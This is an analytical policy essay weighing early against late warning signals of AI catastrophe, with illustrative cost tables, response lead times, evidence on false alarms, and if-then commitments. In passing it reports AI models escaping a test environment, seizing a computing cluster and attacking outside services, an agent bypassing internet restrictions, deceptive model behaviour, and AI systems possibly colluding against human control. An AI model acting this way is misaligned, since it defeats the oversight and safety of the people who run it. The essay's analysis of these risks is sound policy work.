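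Cotra is less sure that defenders will keep up, partly because powerful AI systems might work together against human control. She also fears that companies will use AI mostly to speed up their own research. People outside those companies would then see few small harms before the large ones.

Narayanan was asked to imagine a trial in which AI successfully guided random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching. He would rather tighten controls on the necessary materials than pause AI development, but he could accept some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and open models were too far behind to give attackers the same help.

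Cotra replied that if such a result came in 2027, people might wish they had restricted the most capable open models in 2025. She found the question difficult, because open models also let outsiders see what AI can do and carry out safety research. Narayanan granted that being able to restrict them had some value, but doubted that it outweighed the drawbacks. He thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions because of speculative risks.

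As an alternative, he and Kapoor want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The two argue that restrictions on models can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. They concede that building resilience takes money and coordination among many organisations, and that governments have done little about it so far. A policy that relies on resilience therefore has to start before the evidence is clear.

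The automation of AI research has made the case for acting early more urgent. Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warn that years of progress could happen in months, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They consider this uncertain, but want governments to have auditors inside companies, ways to limit the pace of development, and emergency plans before any such acceleration starts.

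Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and institutions it would need to slow down later.

Cotra and Narayanan do agree on transparency. When she asked what he would make of internal company data showing that AI had taken over team leadership and large spending decisions, he said it would substantially change his views. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 provided some data of this kind, though on the speed of research rather than on how much authority AI had. The study partly supports both of them. Measurement revealed the acceleration, as Narayanan would hope, but Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

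### Which numbers each side would change

The table restates the dispute in terms of the illustration. The last column shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for acting on the late signal to cost less than acting on the early one.

| Number | In the illustration | Waiting and resilience | Acting early | The late signal wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 10% | Lower, or unknown | Higher | Below 3.6% |
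| Cost of early action | 5 | Higher, because of lost benefits and lasting state powers | Lower, if the first steps are modest | Above 12 |
| Share of loss early action prevents | 80% | Lower, because capabilities spread anyway | High, if it keeps later choices open | Below 49% |
| Share of loss late action prevents | 30% | Higher, once defences are in place | Lower, if progress is sudden | Above 58% |
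| False-alarm rate of the early signal | 30% | Higher | Lower, with better access to company data | Above 85% |

The false-alarm rate matters little. Even if it were 80%, the same as the hit rate, and the early signal therefore carried no information, acting on the signal would still be better than waiting, because the burden of early action is so small compared with the harm it prevents. People who reject early warnings as too vague would therefore do better to question how burdensome and effective the response is.

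The case for early action is stronger if the planner dislikes large losses. The planner loses 70 or more in only 2% of cases with the early signal, but in 10% with the late signal, which is every case where the event occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander replied in a reader comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, the critics can't be confident either that restricting AI would make matters worse.

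Choosing between the policies in the illustration doesn't require a precise estimate of the probability. With the other numbers unchanged, one of the two policies that include preparation is best at any probability from about 0.9% to 31%. Between about 0.4% and 0.9%, it is best to wait for the late signal, and below that, to do nothing. Above 31%, it is best to take early action without waiting for a signal. Christiano's estimate is in this highest range, since he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

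## How long responses take, and which warnings leave enough time

The value of an early warning depends on how long a response takes, and responses to AI have taken anything from a few days to more than five years. People have to agree on a response before they can carry it out, so usable lead time breaks down as follows:

usable lead time = lead time − (time to recognise the signal + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out)

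### Four responses and how long they took

Companies can stop their own work fastest. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and according to *Path to Astra* it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

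The next response was probably quicker. An agent bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer, which would make the response slower. In both accounts OpenAI was reacting to incidents, so the pauses show how fast a company can stop but are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast.

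Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 63 months later. The original proposal had no separate rules for such models; legislators added them during the negotiations. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later, not counting the time it took to write and pass the law.

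Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in early January 2020, and British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 11 months later, on 2 December. This was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research. Vaccinating most people took much longer.

The table subtracts these times from three lead times given earlier. The first is the two to three years from the start of data-centre construction to harm. The other two start with OpenAI's August warning about GPT-6 Astra, which came 27 days before the model's release and perhaps five to eight months before a comparable open-weight model. Because the lead times end with different events, the figures are comparable only within a column.

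| Response | Time taken | Construction starts, before harm | Astra warning, before a comparable open-weight model | Astra warning, before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | 5 days | 2 to 3 years | 5 to 8 months | 22 days |
| Developing a vaccine | 11 months | 13 to 25 months | −6 to −3 months | −10 months |
| Starting audits under a signed state law | 17 months | 7 to 19 months | −12 to −9 months | −16 months |
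| Passing and enforcing a law like the AI Act | 63 months | −39 to −27 months | −58 to −55 months | −62 months |

A pause is the only response that can be carried out in the time every warning signal allows. The construction of a new data centre is an early enough warning to leave time to develop a vaccine, but it doesn't show which disease to prepare for.

None of the dated signals leaves enough time to pass a law like the AI Act. In March 2025, METR forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in about 51 months, and more recent data suggest it could take half that time. Europe's enforcement powers began five days before OpenAI's warning about Astra, but only because legislators had started work more than five years earlier. A government that wants legal powers in time therefore has to create them before it knows which model or capability it will need them for.

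An American federal law could also take years. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin suggests drafting legislation now, so it is ready if a shocking incident creates enough support.

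### Why people often ignore vague warnings

Even when officials have time to respond, they may not use it. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl compares surprise attacks that succeeded with ones that intelligence helped to defeat. He concludes that officials prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical information about a particular plot and the willingness to act on it, which he calls receptivity. Strategic warnings, which describe a general danger, seldom prevent an attack by themselves.

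Dahl's brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, describes a 1993 plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and other New York landmarks. The FBI had an informant in the group and arrested the men while they were mixing explosives. A few months earlier, the same agencies had failed to stop the first bombing of the World Trade Center. Dahl thinks the bombing made senior officials more willing to listen.

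His book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks, according to *Constructing Cassandra*, a CIA review of the book. This is a better basis than studying only failures to prevent attacks. But the comparison probably understates the value of strategic warnings. Police can rarely arrest plotters without specific information, and a strategic warning could have persuaded a government to recruit the informants who supplied it.

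*Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) applies the same argument to COVID-19. In January 2019, the head of American intelligence warned Congress about a pandemic, but in the same testimony he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Dahl argues that we can't expect leaders to decide where to act without more specific warnings. Even specific information isn't always enough. In February 2020, President Trump privately described the virus as deadlier than severe flu, but he did not take decisive action.

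The pandemic also shows what strategic warnings can achieve. Dahl believes it would have been much worse without the disease surveillance that governments and health organisations had built up after outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. According to a declassified CIA essay summarised in Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012), strategic warning is meant to let officials move resources, make contingency plans and set up programmes, while tactical warning lets them use what they already have.

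Waiting for a specific warning also assumes that one will come. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, criticises the belief among defence officials that intelligence agencies will provide clear and infallible details of how a war will begin.

Compute trends are closer to strategic warnings about AI, and tests of a finished model are closer to tactical ones. If Dahl is right, officials would be more willing to act on the tests. But while police can stop a plot by arresting the plotters, nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Specific warnings about AI may therefore be useful mainly to people who have already prepared a response.

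### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies published the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform hacking and cyber defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* notes that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's latest models, so some signatories may have known more than they published.

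The warning was urgent but gave organisations little detail to plan around. The agencies named no model, set no capability threshold and gave no number of months. They asked leaders to take five practical steps:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten control over who has access
- rehearse the response to a break-in

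They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

The attack on Hugging Face began 19 days later. OpenAI warned about Astra after 46 days, and the first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaws of Black October came after 117 days. "Months" was therefore a reasonable description, but it was vague enough to fit almost any serious attack in the following year.

In the PHP case, only some of the advice could have helped. The first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws came four days before they were publicly announced, so organisations that relied on installing updates quickly would have been too late. Those that had taken unnecessary systems offline or rehearsed their response would have been better protected. These steps don't require knowing which flaw attackers will use, so an organisation could have started them in June.

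Fist and colleagues report that members of Congress introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that June and the FRONTIER Act in July. There is no evidence that the agencies' warning prompted either bill. Wiblin thinks two later events, the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, did most to build support in Congress. Coxon was an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin's view fits Dahl's account of 1993, in which an attack made officials more receptive to the next warning.

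### What false alarms do to later responses

Acting on vague signals means accepting more false alarms, and people may stop responding if there are too many. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. When an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

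They also found that false alarms and warning lead times had effects of about the same size. Their results suggest that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes or fewer to avoid false alarms.

Surveys disagree about whether people respond less to warnings where false alarms are more common. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during severe weather in the previous month. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual ratio did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely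 to take shelter.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which matter most but don't show what people did. The surveys asked people about their behaviour, which they may misremember or misreport. A harmful effect seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and it doesn't seem to depend on people accurately counting past mistakes.

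More notice can also make people less careful. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which casualties fell as tornado lead times rose to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. This may be because people decide the warning was false when no tornado appears.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI. A false tornado warning usually sends a family to a shelter for a while, but a false AI alarm could waste months of a company's work, so companies and governments may become sceptical after far fewer mistakes. But unlike most households, they can investigate why an alarm was false, and a good explanation might preserve some trust.

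### Deciding in advance

One way to respond faster is to agree on the response before the signal appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposes commitments that Transformer summarises in this form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how soon the capability will arrive. His later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), suggests six capabilities that could deserve this kind of preparation.

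Suppose a signal comes six months before an event. If people need one month to recognise the signal, four to agree on a response and three to carry it out, they finish two months after the event. Agreeing on the response before the signal comes would let them finish two months before the event.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* questions the use of "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically commit governments to particular actions. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The review argues that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people will dispute their importance when they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. It suggests using indicators to guide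 continuing assessment instead.

The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people had written commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause when AI showed deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown it, and companies have not paused. The post concludes that companies should act as if they had made those promises. But nobody made them, so the example is better evidence that people get used to new abilities than that written commitments fail.

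RAND recommends triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but even a trigger used only to prompt a reassessment needs a clear definition. By Anthropic's own measure, AI did large pieces of work or more on over 90% of the company's research in August 2026, but led only 26% of it. Those figures meet the trigger if "substantially automating" research means doing large pieces of the work, but not if it means leading it.

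Thresholds have sometimes worked, as when OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the predefined Critical level. RAND's examples are mostly milestones that nobody had promised to act on, so they are weaker evidence about thresholds with a named owner and a prepared response.

The harder problem is keeping a commitment once it becomes a competitive disadvantage. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses while its competitors continue bears the whole burden but prevents only part of the harm. But the change also makes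 the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks.

Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training that summer, so a company may pause training without a binding pledge. That pause was limited and lasted only weeks. A long pause would be much harder to sustain unless the same rule bound competitors, and creating such a rule by law would involve the long delays shown in the table.

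### Measures that can start on a vague signal

If the useful responses are slow and the early signals vague, it makes sense to start with measures that people are unlikely to regret. Fist and colleagues say such measures should have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk proves small. They also say each measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

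The table compares some of their proposals by the part of a response that each could shorten.

| Measure | How it could save time | Value if automated AI research proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| At least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre | Faster recognition | The centre can test for other dangers |
| Reporting of serious incidents, within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act | Faster recognition | Reveals ordinary safety and security failures |
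| Technology for verifying what data centres are doing | Faster international agreement | Small, unless countries want an agreement for another reason |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Less left to do after a specific warning | Protects against human attackers and natural disease |
| Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | More time before competitors catch up | Disputed, because it costs sales and may worsen relations with China |

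The testing centre is probably the easiest to justify. Its proposed budget equals about an hour of the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026. Better defences would cost far more in total, but they are useful against so many threats that much of the spending would be worthwhile anyway. Chip controls are the least clearly "low-regret", since their benefits depend heavily on how one expects competition with China to develop.

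RAND also favours investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but it warns against a careless version of this argument. Almost any precaution seems minor compared with a catastrophe, and its drawbacks, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. The five conditions rule out some of the worst versions of the argument, but someone still has to judge which drawbacks are small.

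Timing helps determine which measures should come first. A government could order faster incident reporting soon after a worrying test, provided it already had the legal power. A data centre for verification, another of the 23 proposals, would probably take one to two years to build, so work would have to begin while the evidence was still vague, such as a rival's building permit.
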